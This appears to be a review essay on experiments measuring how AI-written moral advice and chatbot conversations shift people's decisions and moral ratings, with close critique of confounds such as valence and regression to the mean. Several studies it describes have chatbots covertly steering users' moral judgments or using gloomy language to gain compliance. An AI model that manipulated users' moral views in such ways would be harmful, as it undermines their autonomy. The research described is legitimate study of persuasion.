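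If reasons did increase the AI's influence in Moscow, the result may differ from the laptop study's because unexplained advice seemed less plausible to the Moscow participants. In the laptop study, AdviceAI had already given participants useful replies, and it recommended something that many people would consider doing. The voice in Moscow had no such record and gave answers that most people would reject. Participants who heard no explanation may have dismissed those answers after only brief thought.

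### Choosing an advisor for its reasons

People may value an AI's reasons even when those reasons do not change their minds. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, from November 2026, examines this by separating agreement with a person's decision from agreement with the values behind it. The researchers gave 121 people from the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots. GPT-5.5 had written the replies in advance.

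In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the three chatbots replied as follows:

| Chatbot | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the values only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself | 40% |
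| Shares both | Go to the party | Being there shows that one cares | 31% |
| Shares the decision only | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens one's reputation | 29% |

The last column shows how often participants, across all the dilemmas, chose each type of chatbot as the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. They most often chose the chatbot that appealed to their values but recommended the option they had not chosen. It led the chatbot that shared both their values and their decision by 8 points, and the one that shared only their decision by 10. Both differences were larger than would usually occur by chance.

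This result is about which advisor people chose. Participants never said what they would do in the dilemmas, before or after reading the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether anyone reconsidered. They inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire. Someone who values caring for others might still have preferred to stay home and prepare, in which case the chatbot classed as disagreeing with them recommended the option they preferred.

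The result also doesn't show that shared values alone attract people. When two chatbots both recommended the option that participants' values favoured, they chose the one that also appealed to those values only about 2 points more often, which could easily be chance. Shared values mattered only in combination with the opposite recommendation. People may like to hear the other side argued from values they share, or they may like to hear it whatever the argument. A fourth chatbot that shared neither the participant's decision nor their values would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

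The preference disappeared when participants chose a chatbot to help with new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job applicants, without seeing what it would say. Choices shifted by 13 points from the chatbot that shared only their values toward the one that also shared their decisions. Because the tasks were different, the shift has several possible causes. One is that relying on an advisor without seeing its reasons requires some deference, so people may give more weight to whether they agreed with its past decisions.

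### Reasons in live conversation

Fixed texts give people no chance to question an argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes one group of users who repeatedly asked for moral verdicts on matters such as spending, dating and careers. They replied with phrases like "you're right" and adopted the AI's standards without independent moral reasoning. These users seem to have deferred to the AI, but a transcript records only what people type, and someone convinced by a good argument might also type "you're right".

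Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared live advice from GPT-5.5 and from other participants. The 423 people deciding had a chance of winning £97 and chose how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. GPT-5.5 wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, and the odds that it gave reasons for its recommendation were ten times as high. People also found its advice much more convincing. Yet average donations were similar, at £26 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice.

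The extra reasons evidently did not produce a large difference in donations, but they may not have consistently favoured larger or smaller ones. GPT-5.5 affirmed what the user was doing or planning in 87% of conversations, so many of its reasons probably supported a decision the user was already leaning toward. Its recommendations also seem to have adapted to users. When asked to make the choice itself, GPT-5.5 gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested an average of £37, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. Anyone who deferred to such a suggestion was deferring partly to preferences they had given the AI.

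## Which kinds of moral argument change minds?

Even if people often follow recommendations without needing reasons, they may follow some more readily than others. In the study where Landes and colleagues gave AdviceAI a useful or an absurd record, egoistic advice changed people's answers by an average of 22.2 points on the 100-point slider, compared with 14.8 for altruistic advice. This exploratory analysis counted movement toward or away from the advice. In the published model, answers moved toward the advice by about 18 points when it was egoistic and 6 to 11 points when it was altruistic, depending on AdviceAI's record.

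Egoistic advice shifted participants' decisions more, but those who read it rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy and its advice as lower in quality, and they were less willing to follow it. Most people lean toward keeping the promise to the uncle, so there were more people whose minds egoistic advice could change. Its larger effect therefore doesn't show that appeals to self-interest are more persuasive than people admit.

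### The confound between content and valence

Suppose 100 people judge the laptop case and 75 of them first choose the altruistic option. Egoistic advice contradicts those 75 people, while altruistic advice contradicts the other 25. If 20% of the people contradicted switch whatever the AI argues, egoistic advice produces 15 switches and altruistic advice produces 5. Egoistic advice then looks three times as persuasive, even though the content of the advice made no difference.

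A slider has a similar problem, because people who start near one end have less room to move toward it. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, people's first answers averaged about 25 points on the altruistic side, which left 75 points of room in the egoistic direction and 25 in the altruistic one. If people in the second study started from about the same place, egoistic advice moved them roughly a quarter of the available distance, and altruistic advice moved them between a quarter and almost a half. This is only a rough calculation from averages, but by this measure egoistic advice no longer looks more persuasive.

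To separate content from valence, researchers need each person's first answer. They can then compare what share of the people whom the advice contradicted switched after each kind of argument. In the example, 15 of 75 switched after one kind and 5 of 25 after the other, which is 20% in both cases. Advice-first experiments, such as those by Krügel and colleagues, don't allow this comparison. Landes and colleagues recorded first answers in their second and third studies and have published their data, so anyone could run the analysis.

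In Wolff's fourth study, altruistic advice reversed 30% of the everyday decisions it contradicted, while egoistic advice reversed 11%. The raw averages in the AdviceAI study are in the opposite order.

Even this comparison is confounded, because altruistic advice contradicted only people who had made the less popular choice, and they may have been less sure of it. A better test would give people with the same first answer different arguments for the same alternative. For example, if people first chose to keep the promise, an AI could urge them all to sell online instead, telling some that they deserve the money and others that it could help a sister in debt. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* varied the values behind a recommendation in this way, but did not include a question about what people would do.

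Some researchers hold valence constant by having the AI contradict everyone, as Tamura and colleagues did with their counterarguments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated an immoral event from 1 to 9, and the researchers told a chatbot to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5. The content of the arguments still varied with direction, because the researchers told the chatbot to stress considerations such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences when raising a rating. Regression to the mean would also move ratings in the intended directions, so this kind of experiment needs a comparison group that nobody tries to persuade.

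### Deontological against utilitarian advice

A control group that reads no advice is useful even when a study doesn't record participants' first answers, because the group's answers show roughly how many people each kind of advice contradicts. Wolff's first two studies both included such a group.

The first study had 1,168 participants, most of them students at Regensburg, who answered online in German. Some read advice attributed to an AI, some read the same advice attributed to a moral expert, and others received no advice. ChatGPT had written the advice beforehand, with a short explanation for each recommendation. For each dilemma, participants who received advice were randomly shown either the deontological or the utilitarian version.

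Three of the nine dilemmas, including a choice between a train and a bus, involve no moral conflict, although the dissertation's summary describes all nine as sacrificial. Wolff dropped one of the three because over 90% of people gave the same answer, which left 7,444 decisions by 1,036 people. Taking the train is not clearly deontological or utilitarian, so those labels mean little for two of the remaining eight dilemmas.

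Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when it came from the AI (95% interval 38% to 122%) and by 78% when it came from the human. Utilitarian advice from either source had no detectable effect. For a typical person and dilemma, the estimated chance of a deontological choice was 42% without advice, 56% after the AI's deontological advice, and 42% after its utilitarian advice.

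Deontological advice contradicted more people than utilitarian advice did, but the difference is too small to explain this result. Deontological advice contradicted about 58% of people, so a rise of 14 points in deontological choices means it persuaded about 24% of them. If utilitarian advice had persuaded the same proportion of the 42% it contradicted, utilitarian choices would have risen by about 10 points. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the actual rise is about 5 points.

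However, this result depends on how the no-advice group answered. The two kinds of advice left people 14 points apart, and people who read no advice answered about the same as people who read utilitarian advice. Reading any advice may make people think harder about the harm involved, moving everyone 7 points toward the deontological option. If each kind of advice then moved people another 7 points in its own direction, the results would be the same even though the two kinds were equally persuasive. Giving the no-advice group a neutral passage about each dilemma would have tested this.

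Wolff suggests that the explanations weakened the utilitarian advice by drawing attention to the harm it recommended. This wasn't tested, because the study didn't include advice without explanations, and ChatGPT's full argument for pushing the man was still persuasive in the follow-up by Krügel and colleagues. Wolff also asked how easy each decision had felt, which might have revealed discomfort. But according to the paper's results section, advice made the hardest dilemmas feel less easy, while according to its discussion, advice made them feel easier.

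Deontological advice may also be more persuasive because it recommends doing nothing. Tamura and colleagues point to research that divides responses to moral dilemmas into sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. In the trolley cases, following the rule against killing also means not pulling the lever or pushing the man, so someone who takes this advice may care about the rule or may simply prefer not to act.

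### Altruistic against egoistic advice

Wolff's second study used 20 everyday dilemmas from the same collection as the laptop case. Ten involved someone close to the participant, such as a friend or relative, and ten a stranger. The sample of 754 came from two surveys with ten dilemmas each. Some people took both, and their repeat participation accounts for about a third of the 5,864 decisions. The advice was again fixed in advance, and the human version supposedly reflected the majority view in an earlier survey.

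Egoistic and altruistic advice both influenced people's choices. Compared with no advice, the AI's egoistic advice raised the odds of an egoistic choice by 65%, and its altruistic advice lowered them by 25%. When the advice was labelled as human, egoistic advice raised the odds by 46% and altruistic advice lowered them by 39%. When Wolff left out the repeat participants, the effect of the AI's altruistic advice narrowly missed statistical significance, while the other three effects remained clear.

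The table shows the share of contradicted people whom each kind of advice persuaded in both studies. This is the rise in the share of people choosing the recommended option, divided by the share who would have chosen the other option without advice. The calculation assumes that nobody reacted against the advice.

| Advice | Chose that option without advice | Won over, AI label | Won over, human label |
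|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 42% | 24% | 25% |
| Utilitarian | 58% | 1% | -5% |
| Altruistic | 63% | 17% | 29% |
| Egoistic | 37% | 19% | 15% |

When labeled as coming from an AI, altruistic and egoistic advice persuaded almost the same share of the people they contradicted. Averaged over both labels, altruistic advice persuaded 23% and egoistic advice 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

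Wolff nevertheless concludes that altruistic advice had a notably stronger effect. The main evidence is that people followed it more often. In the ten dilemmas about close others, the odds that a choice matched the AI's advice were 2.81 times as high when the advice was altruistic. But a choice can match advice that had no influence on it. The no-advice group chose the altruistic option in these dilemmas 62% of the time on average. If everyone had ignored the advice, 62% of choices would still have matched altruistic advice and 38% would have matched egoistic advice, so the odds of a match would have been about 2.7 times as high for altruistic advice.

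The ratio stays the same if both kinds of advice have an equal effect. Suppose *b* is the log-odds of an altruistic choice without advice, and either kind of advice adds *d* to the log-odds of the option it recommends:

log-odds of matching altruistic advice = *b* + *d*

log-odds of matching egoistic advice = −*b* + *d*

The difference is 2*b* for any value of *d*. A ratio of 2.81 is therefore almost exactly what we would expect if altruistic and egoistic advice were equally persuasive.

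Wolff had expected advice to work differently when the dilemma involved a friend or relative, but closeness made no detectable difference to how often people followed the advice. One possible reason is that those dilemmas set the participant's own interests against a friend's, so people may have thought about themselves as much as about the friend.

According to one description of the procedure, participants decided both before and after the advice, but the analysis uses one decision per dilemma and compares groups. If Wolff did record first decisions, they would allow a much larger test of whether the content of the advice matters than was possible in the fourth study.

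### Decisions that resisted ChatGPT's advice

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) also compared advice with no advice, in two studies of Japanese participants. In January 2024, 111 people answered several questions without advice. In February, 1,814 people each read one piece of advice on one of four questions, attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert, and then answered. GPT-4 had written the advice. Eight students rated how persuasive the texts were, and Ikeda chose arguments with similar ratings for the two sides. The other studies of content did not take this precaution.

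| Decision | Answer without advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 50.5% thought it right | Moved answers in both directions |
| Push the man off the bridge | 22.5% thought it right | None detected |
| ¥90,000 now or ¥100,000 in a year | 50.5% took the money now | Moved answers, except when ChatGPT recommended taking the money now |
| Male surgeon with 20 years' experience or female surgeon with 30 | 21.6% chose the man | Advice for the man worked, advice for the woman did little |

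Ikeda suggests that logical advice has little effect on decisions that rest on negative emotion. On this account, people resisted the advice to push someone to their death because the act is horrifying, and they resisted the advice to choose the female surgeon because stereotypes produce negative feelings.

People's initial preferences are enough to explain the surgeon result. Without advice, 78% chose the woman, who had ten more years of experience, so advice to choose the man contradicted 78% of people and advice to choose her contradicted only 22%. More people would therefore have switched to the man than to the woman even if both arguments had been equally persuasive.

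The argument for pushing the man off the bridge had no detectable effect, even though it had about as many people to persuade as the argument for the male surgeon. Ikeda chose the surgeon question to closely match the split on the bridge question, where the argument for pushing contradicted about 78% of people. Something about pushing the man made people resist. It may have been emotion, but people may also have been surer of their answer about the bridge, and Ikeda measured neither emotion nor certainty.

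The no-advice group is an imperfect comparison because its members took part a few weeks earlier, in a survey that included other questionnaires. This matters less for the bridge dilemma, where there was also no detectable difference among the advised groups. But each advised group had only about 113 people, so the advice could still have had a small effect.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence about pushing. In Wolff's fourth study, utilitarian advice persuaded very few people to push the man, but Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's arguments had a large effect. Tamura and colleagues found that their counterarguments worked about as well with the bridge as with the lever. They note that theories linking bridge judgments to emotion are mainly about how people reach a first judgment, and needn't predict how easily an argument will change it.

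### Anger and sadness in a chat window

Ikeda's explanation suggests that an emotional appeal might work where a logical one fails. In *Anger Speaks Louder?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence on a related question. They varied how an AI delivered its argument but kept the words the same.

The 147 people who completed the experiment judged four dilemmas based on two stories. In one story, they decided whether to pay a ransom that would fund further violence by a guerrilla group. In the other, they decided whether to betray a colleague to militants to save a busload of strangers. After each first decision, an AI assistant argued for the opposite choice in 30 to 35 words that GPT-4o had written in advance. One group saw plain text. For the other two groups, the speech bubble around the text moved in a way meant to express anger or sadness. Participants then decided again.

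The AI always contradicted the first decision, so differences between the groups cannot come from whether it agreed or disagreed. The researchers measured how far people's ratings moved away from their first decision on a scale from -3 to 3. The average shift was 0.81 points with the angry bubble, 0.45 with the sad one and 0.34 with plain text. The difference between the angry bubble and plain text was statistically significant, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8 points. The sad bubble had no detectable effect.

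Between 9% and 18% of people changed their decision, depending on the dilemma. Zhang and colleagues found that the angry bubble made people less sure of their first decision, but they do not report the rates of change separately for each bubble, so the study does not show whether the angry one also led more people to change their decision.

It is also unclear whether anger caused the effect. People who saw the angry bubble barely agreed that the assistant seemed angry, with an average rating of 0.34 on a scale from -3 to 3, and they seem to have found it more sad than angry. The bubble's more vigorous animation might instead have drawn more attention to the text. Testing a bubble that moved just as much but expressed joy or surprise would help distinguish these explanations.

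Later evidence from live conversations gives little support to the idea that emotional arguments are generally more persuasive. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers had predicted that emotional reasoning would bring in more donations than rational reasoning, but the chatbots' overall personalities did not detectably affect people's decisions.

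The clearest sign of an emotional effect was that people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot tended to donate more, even though they felt worse, trusted it less and thought it less competent. Genç and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by using gloomy language to make people comply. Only about 45 people talked to each of the eight chatbots, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the chatbots.

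### When the chatbot can answer back

Live conversation may also change which moral principles persuade people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian principles. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the versions and judged it again.

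The researchers measured deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately, using a method called process dissociation. It compares how often people reject harm that serves no greater good with how often they reject harm that does:

utilitarian inclination = share rejected without a greater good − share rejected with one

deontological inclination = share rejected with a greater good ÷ (1 − utilitarian inclination)

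Someone who rejects 90% of the harms that serve no greater good and 50% of those that do scores 0.4 on the utilitarian measure and about 0.83 on the deontological one. The two scores can rise or fall independently, whereas in a single dilemma, favoring one option more means favoring the other less.

Each version of the chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and did not significantly change the other. After the conversations, the two groups were 0.90 standard deviations apart in deontological inclination and 0.98 apart in utilitarian inclination. Utilitarian arguments were about as effective as deontological ones, unlike in Wolff's first study. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but practice alone would probably have shifted the same scores in both groups.

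Unlike a fixed text, the chatbot could respond to objections, and people exchanged two or three messages with it about each dilemma. These exchanges may have given utilitarian arguments time to overcome people's initial reluctance. But the samples and dilemmas also differed from Wolff's, and no experiment has yet compared a fixed utilitarian text with a live utilitarian chatbot on the same dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues have first judgments on all 20 dilemmas, so they could also check whether the chatbot's versions persuaded equal shares of the people they contradicted.

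### What holds after accounting for valence

In everyday dilemmas, altruistic and egoistic advice both change decisions, and altruistic advice persuades at least as large a share of the people it contradicts as egoistic advice does. Wolff's second and fourth studies and the rough calculation from the AdviceAI study all support this. It is uncertain whether altruistic advice is more persuasive, because its clearest advantage appears in the fourth study, where the people it contradicted may have been less sure to begin with.

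In sacrificial dilemmas, people given short written advice that contradicts their view tend to change their minds more often when it tells them to respect a rule than when it tells them to sacrifice someone. The evidence comes from Wolff's first study, the footbridge case in Wolff's fourth study and, less directly, Ikeda's bridge question. This pattern also fits Myers and Everett's finding that people distrust utilitarian advisors, and the 12-country study, in which deontological advice had more influence. But the two kinds of advice did equally well in Wolff's burial-ground case, and the advantage of rule-based advice disappeared in the live conversations that Lyu and colleagues studied.

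The raw totals still matter for estimating a chatbot's effect on a whole population. If most users start out inclined to keep their promises, egoistic advice given to everyone will change more decisions than altruistic advice given to everyone, even if its arguments are no more persuasive.

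## Who gives way, and who holds firm?

Most people who read an argument against their moral decision keep it, but some change their decision after reading the same argument. To find out how the two groups differ, Tamura and colleagues gave people an intelligence test and asked how sure they were of their moral judgments before an AI argued against those judgments.

The researchers, at Kobe University in Japan, individually tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83. Participants took the intelligence test on the first day. On the second day, they read the lever and footbridge dilemmas aloud and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for five, from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in each judgment and how difficult it was to make.

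The experimenter then reminded participants of their answer and played a video of a ChatGPT window in which an argument for the other side appeared bit by bit. GPT-4o had written these arguments in autumn 2024, one for each side of each dilemma. Each made its case from five angles and avoided emotional appeals. Participants read the counterargument aloud, judged the dilemma again, and rated how persuasive the counterargument had been.

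### Older people were surer but switched more

In the lever case, 39% of the older adults and 23% of the students reversed their judgment. In the footbridge case, 41% and 32% did. The age difference across both dilemmas was not statistically significant (p = .08), although the older adults' ratings in the lever case moved significantly further than the students' did.

Older adults reversed their lever decisions more often than students did, which is odd because they were surer of their first answers (3.7 out of 5, against 2.9) and confident people generally switched less. Their odds of a reversal were about twice as high as students', and 4.6 times as high after the researchers adjusted for confidence and their other measures. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from 1.4 to 15, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

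Age may not be the cause, since 84% of the students had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the older adults. The researchers also adjusted for chatbot use, but only nine students had never used a chatbot and only nine older adults had, which left little data for separating the effect of experience from that of age. The content of the advice is another possible cause. Most of the counterarguments were against pulling the lever, because 65% of participants had first approved of it, and Tamura and colleagues cite earlier evidence that older people give more weight to moral rules.

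Intelligence scores mattered only in the footbridge case, where older adults who reversed their judgment had scored lower on nine of the test's ten parts than those who did not. These were raw scores, which tend to fall with age, so the people who switched may simply have been the older members of a group aged 65 to 83, but a separate analysis of both age groups found the same pattern using IQ scores adjusted for age. In that analysis, an IQ 15 points lower went with about two and a half times the odds of switching. The older adults' average IQ was 116, so those with lower scores were not necessarily below the average for the general population.

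### Doubt before the argument

Confidence and difficulty are the most useful of these predictors because participants rated both before they saw any counterargument. In the lever case, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of a reversal by 43%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 2 would have about a 25% chance at 4. In the footbridge case, the effect was in the same direction but narrowly missed significance. Each extra point of difficulty raised the odds of a reversal by just over 40% in both dilemmas.

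Part of this could come from counting reversals, because people who start near the midpoint of a scale need to move less to cross it. People who choose 3 or 4 are probably less sure than those who choose 1 or 6, and the analysis did not adjust for the first rating.

Without a no-advice group, the study also can't show whether less confident people are more open to an AI's advice or just more likely to change their answers anyway. Low confidence would still be useful to know about, since many chatbot users haven't made up their minds. Tamura and colleagues cite a similar result from Ikeda, but Ikeda's participants answered only once, after the advice, so their ratings couldn't measure confidence in a decision made before it.

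### Offloading or susceptibility?

The title of the Kobe study gives two possible explanations for its results, "cognitive offloading" and "susceptibility to moral persuasion". Cognitive offloading means using something external, such as a phone reminder, to save mental effort. Tamura and colleagues suggest that older adults with fewer mental resources may have used the counterargument in place of some of their own reasoning.

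The data fit the offloading account, but the same results would appear if nobody offloaded anything. People who found the decision harder switched more, and so did people with lower scores in the footbridge case. Someone who already thought the question was close is more likely to be convinced by five well-organised points, and so is someone who struggles to find the flaw in them.

As in the laptop study, repeating their first answer would have taken these participants the least effort, and they had to read the whole counterargument aloud whatever they decided. Offloading would be more plausible if people could choose whether to consult the AI and those who found the dilemma hardest consulted it most often.

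Susceptibility therefore has slightly better support, but only if it means that some people changed their decisions more than others. The word usually also implies that people gave way to an argument they should have resisted. The experiment can't show that, because it had only one argument for each side of each dilemma. An experiment with both strong and weak arguments could show such a vulnerability if lower-scoring participants followed both equally while others followed only the strong ones. The researchers say that the changes might have been sensible revisions.

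The experimenter's presence may also have contributed. A person who hears their answer repeated back, followed by an AI's argument against it, could easily conclude that the answer was wrong. The researchers seem to have anticipated this, because they told participants afterwards that the AI had not found their judgment incorrect.

Evidence from another setting makes the effort-saving account look less general. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that the people whose opinions moved most were more agreeable, more extraverted and more trusting of language models, and had a higher need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). People who enjoy thinking have little reason to leave it to a chatbot, though enjoying it isn't the same as scoring well on a test.

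### When researchers take the measurement

A predictor of who gives way is easier to interpret if researchers measure it before they give the advice, because people who have just been persuaded may describe the advice, the advisor or even the original problem differently from people who have not.

| Predictor | Study | Timing | Link with changing one's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first judgment | Tamura and colleagues | Before the advice | Less switching, clear only for the lever |
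| Difficulty of the dilemma | Tamura and colleagues | Before the advice | More switching in both dilemmas |
| Age | Tamura and colleagues | Fixed beforehand | More switching among older adults, clear only for the lever |
| IQ | Tamura and colleagues | A day before the advice | Less switching at higher scores, footbridge only |
| Trust in AI | Tamura and colleagues | After the second judgment | None detected |
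| Helpfulness of the advice | Wolff | Same stage as the second answer | More switching |

Wolff's helpfulness ratings have this problem, and so do the Kobe persuasiveness ratings, which participants gave after their second judgment. The Kobe ratings averaged about 3.5 out of 5 in both dilemmas, and the researchers sensibly used them only to compare the dilemmas.

The absence of a link with trust needs a different explanation. If following ChatGPT's argument had made people trust AI more, measuring trust afterwards would have created a link. But the sample was small and could have missed one. In the lever case, the interval for people one standard deviation above average in trust runs from 15% lower odds of switching to twice the odds of a person with average trust. That range is compatible with the link reported in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*.

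Sheen's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, tested whether different people respond to different arguments. In live conversations, GPT-3.5 argued for a legal market in kidneys, using utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments. The 632 American participants rated their attitude before and after, and a control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. Sheen expected self-described rational decision-makers to respond better to the utilitarian and deontological arguments, and intuitive ones to the emotional and narrative arguments. Decision style made no detectable difference. Participants described their style after the conversation but before their second rating, so the conversation could have affected their answers, although a few minutes with a chatbot seems unlikely to change much how people see themselves.

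Fear of being wrong might also predict who gives way, but the Kobe researchers did not measure it. A single question about it would mix two fears that could have opposite effects. Someone afraid of having made a moral mistake might welcome a correction, while someone afraid of looking foolish might refuse to admit that the first answer needed one.

### Arguing back

Traits and ratings don't show what people do when an AI disagrees with them. In a live conversation they can object, but *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino and Jung, 2026, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) reports experiments in which people objected less when they thought they were talking to a machine.

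In one study, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others to an AI. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to move each person toward the opposite of their initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

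Tomaino's explanation has two steps. First, people enjoy changing someone's mind, but they see little point in arguing with an AI because they think its position is fixed. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that its views were hard-coded or that it could not really hold an opinion. Second, arguing makes people harder to persuade, because every objection requires them to find another reason for what they already think.

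People might also go silent because they have been persuaded and have no more objections. Other experiments in the series make it less likely that this is the full explanation. People argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when Tomaino and Jung told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when people received a single message that they couldn't reply to. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how large the advantage was to begin with.

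The one-way result is consistent with experiments that labeled the same moral advice as coming from either an AI or a human. Krügel and colleagues, Wolff, and Aydin and Malle all used fixed texts, and none found that the AI label made advice more persuasive. This is what we would expect if Tomaino is right, because nobody in those experiments could reply.

The mechanism also does not depend on the quality of what an AI writes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces AI's advantage over champion debaters and other skilled persuaders to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. In Tomaino's experiments, however, the same model wrote for both groups, so the label alone made the difference.

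### Would it happen with a moral question?

The choice of when to exercise has few consequences and wrongs nobody, unlike a decision about a promise to an uncle. Some of Tomaino's reasoning should still apply, because people who think a chatbot's opinion on exercise is hard-coded will probably think the same of its opinion on promises. But people may defend a moral position for reasons other than persuasion. They may want to show what they stand for, or feel that leaving a bad argument unanswered would be a kind of agreement. Those motives would remain even if the other side could never be persuaded.

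Experiments on false beliefs show that the effect doesn't extend to every topic. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes live conversations in which a model argued against the beliefs of 955 people. Their confidence fell by similar amounts whether the researchers introduced the model as an AI or a human expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell further when people thought they were talking to a human.

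*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, apparently the paper on that experiment, also tested the first step of the explanation. People felt that the AI threatened their freedom more than the supposed human did. They did not report arguing back less with the AI and, if anything, reported arguing slightly more (0.2 standard deviations, p = .06). This measure relied on participants' perceptions of the discussion, and they may not remember how often they said "but". Tomaino's measure came from the wording of the conversations. People seem at least as likely to feel pushed around when a chatbot tells them that they have behaved badly.

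The second step is also uncertain. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side of a political issue against an AI ended up 0.43 standard deviations less extreme than people who wrote an essay with no AI partner. This suggests that arguing with a chatbot doesn't guarantee that people will hold firm. The result doesn't contradict Tomaino, because participants might have moved even further if they had only listened.

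In a simple, direct test, researchers could have a model contradict people's first decision about the laptop in a live conversation, tell half of them that the model was a person, and count the objections. They could tell another group that the AI changes its position when given a good argument. If that group objected more and switched less, the mechanism would apply to at least one everyday dilemma.

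### Who asks an AI for moral advice?

Most people in these experiments received advice they had not asked for, and people who do ask may respond differently. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, surveyed 695 US adults in March and September 2025 about how often they sought moral advice from chatbots. Those who prayed and attended religious services more often also sought such advice more often, with a correlation of just over 0.3 in both surveys. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

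Religious participants seem to have asked chatbots for moral advice more mainly because they sought moral advice more in general. They also turned more to non-religious human and other sources, and this habit statistically accounted for most of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots. They were more inclined to regard chatbots as a moral authority, too. The link was stronger among people with better access to other sources of advice, so a lack of alternatives doesn't seem to explain it. However, Zheng and colleagues measured everything in a single survey, so they can't show which came first.

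It is hard to say whether people who ask chatbots for moral advice are easier to sway than the average volunteer. They might defer more readily if they regard the chatbot as an authority, but those who also ask a sister, a friend and a colleague will hear other views before deciding, which no experiment with a single advisor reproduces. Tamura and colleagues asked only whether participants had ever used a chatbot, and someone who uses one to write emails may never have asked it a moral question.

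## Do the changes last, and do they reach behaviour?

Most experiments so far asked people for a second answer within minutes of the advice, and their answers had no real consequences. Someone who agrees with a chatbot might change their mind a few days later, or might act differently when they face the decision in real life. A few researchers have gone back to participants weeks or months later, and a few have put real money at stake.

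### Two weeks after a hidden attempt to persuade

The boldest claim about lasting change comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, which reports an experiment at the University of Hong Kong. The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. They also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The events included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

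After rating an event, participants had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the event again. The chatbot ran on Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. In four of the conversations, it discussed the event and followed hidden instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. To lower a rating, for example, it might ask about the pressure the wrongdoer was under or whether the harm could be undone. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events once more.

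| Conversation | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter arguments raised ratings by 1.25 points and the lenient ones lowered them by 0.5. Two weeks later, the changes from the first rating were slightly larger, at about 1.5 and 0.7 points. The researchers say the effects grew stronger, but neither increase was statistically significant. The first row has fewer people because the other 21 rated all four of their discussed events 5 or higher.

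### Persuasion or regression to the mean?

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but regression to the mean would also move them in those directions. The average change in the neutral conversations is a poor check on this, because first ratings in that condition averaged close to the middle of the scale. Falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would largely have cancelled out.

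The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. They divided the change in each rating by the first rating, counting movement in the intended direction as positive for events the chatbot discussed, and upward movement as positive for the neutral conversations. Suppose a person rates two events at 8 and later rates both at 7, without any influence. If the chatbot tried to lower the first rating, that event scores 1/8, or 0.125. If the second event was paired with a chat about pets, it scores -0.125. The chatbot appears to have persuaded the person, although both ratings fell by the same amount.

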